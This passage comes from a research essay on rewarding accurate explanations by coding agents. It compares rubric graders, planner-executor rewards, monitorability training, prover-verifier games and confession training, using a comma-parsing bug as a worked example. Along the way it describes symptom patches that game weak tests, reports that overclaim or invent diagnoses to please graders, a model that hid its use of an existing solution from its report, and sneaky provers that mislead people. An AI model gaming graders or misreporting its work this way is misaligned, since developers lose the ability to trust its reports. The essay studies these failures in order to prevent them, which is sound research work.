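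If $R(e)$ is the test result and $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, the reward works out as

$$R=\gamma\,R(e)+(1-\gamma)\,s_{\text{rubric}},\qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1$$

Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2, any passing session scores above any failing one. Unlike ReCode's gate, this reward still distinguishes between failures. An agent that found `parse_price` but made a typo can score above one that never opened the right file.

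Models trained with the rubric reward fixed more SWE-bench Verified issues than models trained on tests alone from the same fine-tuned starting point. The 30-billion-parameter model fixed 63.5% with the rubric reward, compared with 61.1% with tests alone, and used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The 4-billion-parameter model fixed 38.9%, compared with 36.2%. Each gap is about a dozen issues out of 500. The smaller model had fixed 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so training on tests alone seems to have made it slightly worse.

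The formula is a plain sum, which failed in ReCode. It works here, probably because the tests carry more weight and the rubric mostly concerns actions that an agent can't fake by writing better prose, such as which functions it changes.

For the same reason, the rubric score mainly grades the edit and the search for it. A rubric that says the fix belongs in `parse_price` would mark down the comma patch even though the invoice test passes. Suppose it gives the root-cause fix 1.0 and the comma patch 0.3, and the weak tests pass them 50% and 70% of the time, as before. With $\gamma=0.7$, the average rewards are

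$$0.7\times0.5+0.3\times1.0=0.65\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$$

Training now favors the root-cause fix, which ReCode's reward could not achieve. With $\gamma=0.8$, however, the root-cause fix scores 0.60 and the symptom patch 0.62, so training favors the symptom patch again. This weight protects training from a scorer that is easily fooled, but it also limits how much the scorer can make up for weak tests.

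The scheme depends on a correct rubric. If the rubric names the wrong function, training steers the agent there. The scorer also picks up some of the tests' mistakes, because one of the two kinds of pairs it learns from ranks a session that passed above one that failed. None of the kinds of criterion that *SWE-TRACE* lists covers whether the agent's stated diagnosis is true or whether its edit matches that diagnosis. An agent that fixed `parse_price` while blaming the addition in `invoice_total` could therefore get full marks.

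### Testing a plan on a second model

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, come closer to scoring the match. They split the work between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and an executor, whose weights never change, reads it and writes the code. Only the planner learns. To find out whether a plan $d$ helps, they run the executor several times with the plan and several times without, and take the difference in pass rates:

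$$u(d)=V(d)-V(\varnothing)$$

Here $V(\varnothing)$ is the pass rate without a plan. A separate model scores the quality $g(d)$ of the plan against a rubric, having learned from good plans and versions with deliberately planted errors. The reward is

$$R=\tfrac12 R(e)+\tfrac12\,g(d)\,u(d)$$

For example, if the executor passes three times out of three with the plan and once out of three without it, $u$ is 0.67. If the plan's quality score is 0.8 and the program passes, the reward is about 0.77. A plan with the same quality score that made no difference to the executor's pass rate would receive 0.5 when the program passed.

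Ordinary GRPO scores a diagnosis by the single edit that followed it, so one typo can give a good plan a low score. This estimate of $V(d)$ avoids that problem. If the executor would have deleted the comma in `invoice_total` regardless of the plan, $u$ would be zero and the quality score would have no effect, so the reward favors reasoning that changes the code.

On programming exercises, the average pass rate was 52.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen planner trained only on the executor's test results. The full reward raised it to 54.9%, and two other model families improved by similar amounts. When Han, Shi and colleagues removed $u$ and just added the quality score, the average fell to 51.6%, below training on test results alone. Much as in ReCode and PROF, a score for how good the reasoning looks does harm unless it is linked to what the reasoning achieves.

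The plan is still tied to the tests, though. Suppose that the executor passes 40% of the time without a plan, 70% with a plan to patch the invoice code (the symptom) and 50% with a plan to fix `parse_price` (the root cause). Even with a perfect quality score, the root-cause plan earns only $0.25+0.5\times0.1=0.30$ on average. The symptom plan earns at least 0.35, whatever its quality score, so the planner would learn to recommend patching the invoice code. The plan and the code would at least agree, so a developer who read the plan would know what change to expect.

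Separating the two models helps with that agreement. In the earlier simulation of weak tests, the edit drifted towards symptom patches faster than the diagnosis changed, and a frozen executor can't drift. But most coding agents use one model for both jobs, and Han, Shi and colleagues tested that arrangement only on mathematics, where the planner also solved problems better by itself.

### Private reasoning and explanations for the user

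Most of these methods score text that a commercial coding agent would keep private. The main objection is that scoring this reasoning can make it reveal less about the model's intentions, so some developers leave it unscored.

A partial answer is to reward the reasoning for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a training stage based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning $Z$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output $Y$ when the reader already has the prompt $X$:

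$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

$H$ is entropy, measured here in bits. Suppose an agent patches `parse_price` half the time and `invoice_total` half the time, so a reader who has only the bug report has one bit of uncertainty about which function the agent will change. If the agent blames `parse_price` in the same words every time, its diagnosis removes none of that uncertainty and the score is zero. If the diagnosis always reveals which function the agent will change, the score is one bit.

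This scores the match between explanation and edit more directly than any of the methods above, without labels or a grader that the model could learn to please. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that reasoning and output became more consistent across their experiments, and that the training restored informative reasoning in models where earlier training had degraded it. But the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, and neither does Yu and colleagues' reward for reasoning that affects the answer. An agent that falsely blamed the invoice code and then patched it would score very well.

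The objection has less force for explanations addressed to the user, such as progress updates and work reports. Developers value private reasoning as evidence partly because nobody has trained it to look good, whereas imitation and preference training have already shaped messages to the user to suit their readers. Scoring these messages for accuracy rewards the model for being right instead of for pleasing the reader, and developers can leave the private reasoning unscored and compare the messages with it. If an update attributes the bug to `parse_price` but the private reasoning attributes it to the addition, the comparison would reveal the difference.

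The separation is imperfect, because the same weights produce the messages and the reasoning, so training on the messages may also change the reasoning. Still, a developer could ask the agent to state its diagnosis in a visible update before it edits, and score that update instead of the reasoning. The diagnosis would still influence the edit, because the model reads its own update as it continues. The score would need to reflect both whether the update is true and whether the edit acts on it. For the comma patch, a grader would have to confirm the update's diagnosis that `parse_price` is at fault, then notice that the patch does not change `parse_price`.

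## Can a rubric grader score an explanation without rewarding persuasion?

A rubric grader, a language model that scores an output against a written list of criteria, could make both of those checks. But its scores train the model that writes the explanations, and that model can raise its score by making them more convincing as well as more accurate.

### How a rubric grader works

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, built one at the company Scale AI. An agent first explores the project as it stood before the fix and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, typically about 20 when the agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The criteria cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the bug report asks, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$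 of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). A second model then gives each criterion a mark $s_i$ of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric for the `parse_price` bug has three criteria: `parse_price` accepts commas (weight 3), the invoice for "1,200" comes to 1200 (weight 3), and the patch leaves the tests alone (weight 2). The root-cause fix meets all three and scores 1. The comma patch in `invoice_total` misses the first criterion and scores 5/8, or 0.63, although both patches pass the invoice test.

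The agent has to read the code to write that first criterion. If it had only the bug report, it could require only correct invoices, which the comma patch produces. When Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude write rubrics without access to the project, the share of bugs fixed by patches selected using those rubrics fell by 4.0 percentage points for one coding model and 1.4 for another.

What the judge reads matters just as much. Raghavendra and colleagues give it the bug report, the rubric and the final patch. They withhold the agent's reasoning and tool calls because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly sway a judge. This removes one way to persuade the judge, but it also leaves the judge unable to grade the explanation, which it never sees.

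A developer can add the rubric score to the test result, as *SWE-TRACE* does, or count it only when the tests pass, as ReCode does with its process score. The developer can also leave the reward unchanged and use the rubric to choose which attempts the model learns from.

### What published rubrics for coding agents score

Raghavendra and colleagues score only the patch. They used their rubrics to pick the best of 16 attempts at each bug and left training with them for future work. The rubrics catch some patches that pass the tests but fix only a symptom. In one matplotlib bug, saving a figure with a small inset plot could crash the program. An agent's patch avoided the crash by giving the inset a size of zero, which satisfied the tests but made the layout ignore the inset. The patch scored poorly because the rubric also required the inset to keep its position and size.

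A low score isn't always deserved, though. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review failed criteria for patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It judged 54% of these failures useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were of little use, for instance because the criterion allowed only one way of fixing the bug. The developers' own patches averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics. A model trained with such a rubric as its reward would learn to satisfy some arbitrary criteria along with the sensible ones.

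Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They told the rubric-writing agent to include only criteria that any correct fix could meet, and they hid the weights from the judge. They then scored 7,291 patches with known test results. Given a passing and a failing patch for the same bug, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time. GRPO depends on this kind of comparison between attempts at the same task. But passing patches that resembled the developers' version still scored higher than other passing patches, and the judge missed some defects that stopped the code from running. It could miss a typo that crashes `parse_price`, so a rubric like this works better alongside tests than in place of them.

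Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) did use a rubric in reinforcement learning, in *Orchard*, a training framework from Microsoft Research. Their judge reads the whole session, reasoning included, and gives each of seven criteria a score from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The patch is small, fixes the root cause and stays in files the agent read | 0.15 |
| The agent's own tests reproduce the bug | 0.18 |
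| They cover edge cases | 0.12 |
| They make precise checks | 0.15 |
| They would catch a wrong patch | 0.14 |
| The agent checked that it had not broken anything else | 0.12 |
| The agent really ran its checks and acted on failures | 0.14 |

This rubric guards against some empty assurances. The judge must be skeptical and cite commands and outputs, and a script that prints "passed" without checking anything gets zero for precision. But no criterion covers whether the closing message is accurate, and, as in *SWE-TRACE*, a false diagnosis doesn't lower the agent's score.

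The small weight on the fix also limits how much the rubric can penalize symptom patches. If two agents test their work equally well, but one fixes `parse_price` and the other patches `invoice_total`, their scores differ by at most 0.15. In the earlier example, weak tests passed symptom patches 70% of the time and root-cause fixes 50% of the time. If a developer gave the tests and this rubric equal weight, the symptom patch would on average gain 0.10 from the tests and lose at most 0.075 from the rubric, so training would still favor it.

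Better testing habits could help indirectly, since an agent that tries several inputs is more likely to notice that the refund form is wrong. But the judge uses the official tests and the developers' patch as its standard for good testing. If the official tests cover only invoices, an agent that tests only invoices may look thorough.

Peng and colleagues report that the agent's testing improved during training, but their evidence is a rising score from the same judge that supplied the reward. The share of bugs fixed is a more independent measure, and it was only 0.6 percentage points higher than with their outcome reward, or three more bugs out of 500.

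Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to choose training examples at ByteDance. At each step of a session, the model proposed up to five actions, and a judge that could see the developers' patch picked one. The judge gave equal weight to following a standard debugging workflow, gaining useful information, making strategic progress, and avoiding errors and repetition. The model then learned to imitate the sessions that ended in a passing patch. The workflow ends with a summary of the changes, so the judge could favor an agent for writing one, but no criterion covers whether the summary is true.

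The rubric helped even when the judge was worse than the model at fixing bugs. In a second experiment, the starting model fixed 48% of the benchmark's bugs and the judge fixed 43%. With the rubric, the trained model fixed 50.6%, compared with 46.8% when examples were selected using tests alone. This is encouraging for grading explanations, although the judge saw the developers' patch, which presumably made its job much easier.

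The table below compares the main results on SWE-bench Verified. The second-to-last column compares each rubric with an outcome reward, which was the best other selection method, and the last column compares each rubric with selection by tests alone.

| | What the judge scores | Use of the score | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | the final patch | choosing among 16 attempts | 50.2% | 54.2% |
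| Peng and colleagues | the agent's own testing, and a little for the patch | reinforcement learning reward | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | each action in the session | choosing examples to imitate | 36.6% | 42.6% |

So rubrics can improve patches, but none of these results shows what happens when a rubric grades the explanation. Cursor's communication reward for Composer 2 and Cognition's rubrics for SWE-1.5 may come closer to grading explanations, but neither company has published its criteria.

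### What Mythos 5 learned from its graders

The best evidence on the side effects comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Some coding environments in Mythos 5's training used another model to grade its behavior. Anthropic sorted its environments by how likely Mythos 5 was to exploit such graders, then looked for signs that Mythos 5 was aware of being graded.

Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short texts. It applied the tool at 50 random points in each session and had Claude decide whether the resulting texts referred to a grader. Most references were only to a grader's existence. Some were about how an action would look to the grader, and these came almost exclusively from the high-risk environments. Both kinds became more common there as training went on, though references to a grader's existence increased more. The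 model's written reasoning hardly ever included either kind. The tool sometimes produces text that doesn't reflect what the model represents, but a simpler measurement of the model's internal activity showed a similar pattern across environments.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals associated with being graded while the model worked in the high-risk environments. In its messages to the user, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct ("virtue signaling"), or declared that it had followed instructions. Its behavior score also fell. The content and implementation of its solutions seemed to change little, although Anthropic did not quantify this.

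This suggests that part of the model's behavioral score had come from presentation. Training favors whatever raises a score, and whether a claim of compliance is true affects the score only if the grader checks it.

Even a grader that never makes a mistake can encourage an agent to declare in every report that it followed the instructions, without checking. Suppose a true declaration adds 0.1 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.1. If the agent followed the instructions in 80% of sessions, declaring compliance every time gains 0.06 on average. Checking first and declaring compliance only when it is true would gain 0.08. The stock sentence therefore earns three quarters of the reward available, and it is probably much easier to learn than an honest check.

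Another session in the card shows how awareness of a grader might affect an explanation. The project's history contained a finished solution to the task, and the instructions did not forbid looking at it. Mythos 5 used it, justified the choice as ordinary engineering, and did not mention the solution in its final report. When the model justified this choice, the translation tool described reasoning "that must appear as 'good engineering practice'". The omission can be confirmed from the report itself, but the motive is inferred from the tool's output, and the tool is imperfect.

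Anthropic takes a milder view and describes the effects as mainly superficial. It found no egregious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the model's grader awareness, so the model's better conduct does not seem to depend on thinking about a grader. Signs of awareness were also rare when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use reduced the three habits, but awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also encourage them. Anthropic concludes that the results are no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that developers should monitor grader awareness because too much of it could affect how training carries over to real use.

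That seems a fair reading of the risk of serious misbehavior. The result is more worrying for the quality of explanations, because the change was in presentation. The habits aren't necessarily dishonest, and a user may well want to know about a judgment call. But if the model declares compliance in every report to raise its score, the declaration no longer helps a reader decide which reports to trust.

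Anthropic ran these experiments on a version of the model that differs from the released Mythos 5, so the results may not fully apply to the released model. Anthropic also doesn't compare the model with one trained without the behavioral graders, so the claim that the graders taught these habits is only a reasonable inference.

### Checking claims against the diff and the logs

A grader has less room to reward presentation if it compares each claim with evidence that the agent can't improve by writing well. For a bug fix, that evidence includes the diff, the log of commands and their outputs, and the behavior of the code when the grader runs it. A rubric for the `parse_price` bug could have four criteria:

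| Criterion | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis names the real cause | 3 | the code, and the result of calling `parse_price` on "1,200" |
| The edit changes the cause that the diagnosis names | 3 | the diff |
| Every claim in the report is true | 3 | the diff and the command log |
| The report mentions any caller that still gets a wrong number | 2 | runs of the refund form and the sales report |

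The rubric gives no points for tone, length or claims of good conduct. The next table shows the rubric scores for five sessions that all pass the invoice test and would get the full outcome reward. The third row is the original session.

| Diagnosis blames | Edit changes | Report | Real cause (3) | Edit matches (3) | Claims true (3) | Gaps mentioned (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
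| `parse_price` | `parse_price` | prices with commas now work | yes | yes | yes | yes, none remain | 1.00 |
| `parse_price` | `invoice_total` | invoices now work, but the refund form and sales report don't | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.73 |
| `parse_price` | `invoice_total` | invoices now work | yes | no | yes | no | 0.55 |
| `parse_price` | `invoice_total` | the whole shop now works | yes | no | no | no | 0.27 |
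| `invoice_total`, for not cleaning its input (false) | `invoice_total` | invoices now work | no | yes | yes | no | 0.55 |

Saying little earns a low score under this rubric. If the agent made the comma patch but wrote no diagnosis and left the report empty, it would score 0.27, meeting only the criterion on true claims because an empty report contains no false ones.

The criterion on matching edits needs some judgment. A user may have asked for a change to invoices only, or another team may own `parse_price`. In either case, the second row describes the right behavior, and whoever writes the rubric should allow full credit for an edit elsewhere if the agent explains the reason.

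Adding this score to the test result would probably improve the report before it improved the edit. With 70% of the weight on the weak tests and 30% on the rubric, the root-cause fix scores $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times1=0.65$ on average. The comma patch scores 0.57 with the false claim about the whole shop, 0.65 with the original report, and 0.71 with the report that mentions the remaining failures. Training would favor the symptom patch with a candid report. The root-cause fix would score highest only if the tests had less than about 58% of the weight. The candid report would still be useful, because a developer who reads that the refund form is broken can ask for a proper fix.

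The accuracy score should also count when the tests fail. If a developer applied ReCode's gate to work reports, an agent with a failing patch would get the same reward whether it admitted the failure or hid it.

The first criterion is the weakest point. An agent can satisfy the second by changing its edit to fit its diagnosis, or by changing its diagnosis to fit its edit, as in the last row. That row should score 0.55, but a judge that accepts the false diagnosis would raise it to 0.82, above the candid report on the comma patch. If judges accepted such diagnoses more than two-thirds of the time, inventing a cause to suit the patch would score higher on average than reporting candidly.

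Running the code makes the judge less likely to reward a persuasive but wrong explanation. A call to `parse_price` with "1,200" returns 1, whatever the agent says. But that result doesn't show whether the function should accept commas, so the judge also needs to check the documentation or the function's other callers. For difficult bugs, it would be safer to compare the explanation with a reference diagnosis from the people who fixed the bug, though this is far more expensive than a test.

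Another safeguard is to keep the agent's wording away from the judge. One model could turn the diagnosis and the report into a list of plain claims, such as "the agent ran the refund tests", and a second could check each claim without seeing the original text. Confident phrasing and statements about the agent's own diligence would then have little influence. The first model could still drop or soften a claim, however. None of the rubric papers above tried this with explanations.

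Specific instructions seem to help a judge find false claims. The detector from Yang and colleagues missed far fewer unfaithful reports than the same model did with only a general request. But the agents that wrote those reports had not trained against that detector. Raghavendra and colleagues list rubric exploitation among the problems to solve before anyone uses their method as a reward.

### Explanations that a weaker reader can check

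An older approach rewards an explanation for being easy to check, without a list of criteria. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller model to judge them. The large model earned reward for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The small model learned to tell the two apart from the known answers, and the researchers repeated the process over several rounds.

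The method trains the grader, a small model, to resist persuasion. The grader became harder to fool, and people with little time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful ones. By contrast, training the large model only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same process produces a model that is good at misleading people, which developers would have to keep out of their products.

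A version for bug fixing could give the small model the bug report, the diagnosis and the diff, and ask whether the fix is correct. This might catch the problem in the original session, since even a weak reader could notice that the diagnosis places the bug in `parse_price` while the diff changes only `invoice_total`. But the method needs reliable labels, which in mathematics come from known answers. If they came from the invoice test, the comma patch would count as correct, and the large model would earn reward for making it convincing. The small model would learn to ignore the mismatch or even to treat it as a sign that the fix is correct. Even with good labels, an explanation that is easy to check may not be faithful.

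### A separate report that earns reward only for honesty

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) takes the opposite approach and leaves the original answer alone. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the model followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower that reward.

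Training steadily pushes confessions towards whatever the judge rewards, just as training on a communication score does with work reports. If the trainer applies the honesty score only to the confession, the agent can't make up for a bad confession with a passing patch.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is promising, but the figure is lower partly because the total includes cases in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess.

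A confession can reveal only errors that the model has recognized. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. The agent in the original session had traced the bug to `parse_price`, so it could have confessed that its patch left the fault in place. An agent that mistakenly believed the addition was at fault could not have corrected its diagnosis by confessing.

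Persuasion can still affect the score, because a judge has to decide whether a confession is honest. OpenAI argues that telling the truth should usually be the easiest way to score well, since a false account has to be consistent with everything else in the session. That is plausible when the judge can see the diff and the logs, but much less so when it sees only the agent's prose.

Confessions also don't change the symptom patch or the misleading report, so they help only if someone reads them. A developer could have a program compare each confession with its report. If the model writes in the report that the whole shop now handles commas, but writes in the confession that it changed only the invoice code, a person should look at the patch before anyone merges it.
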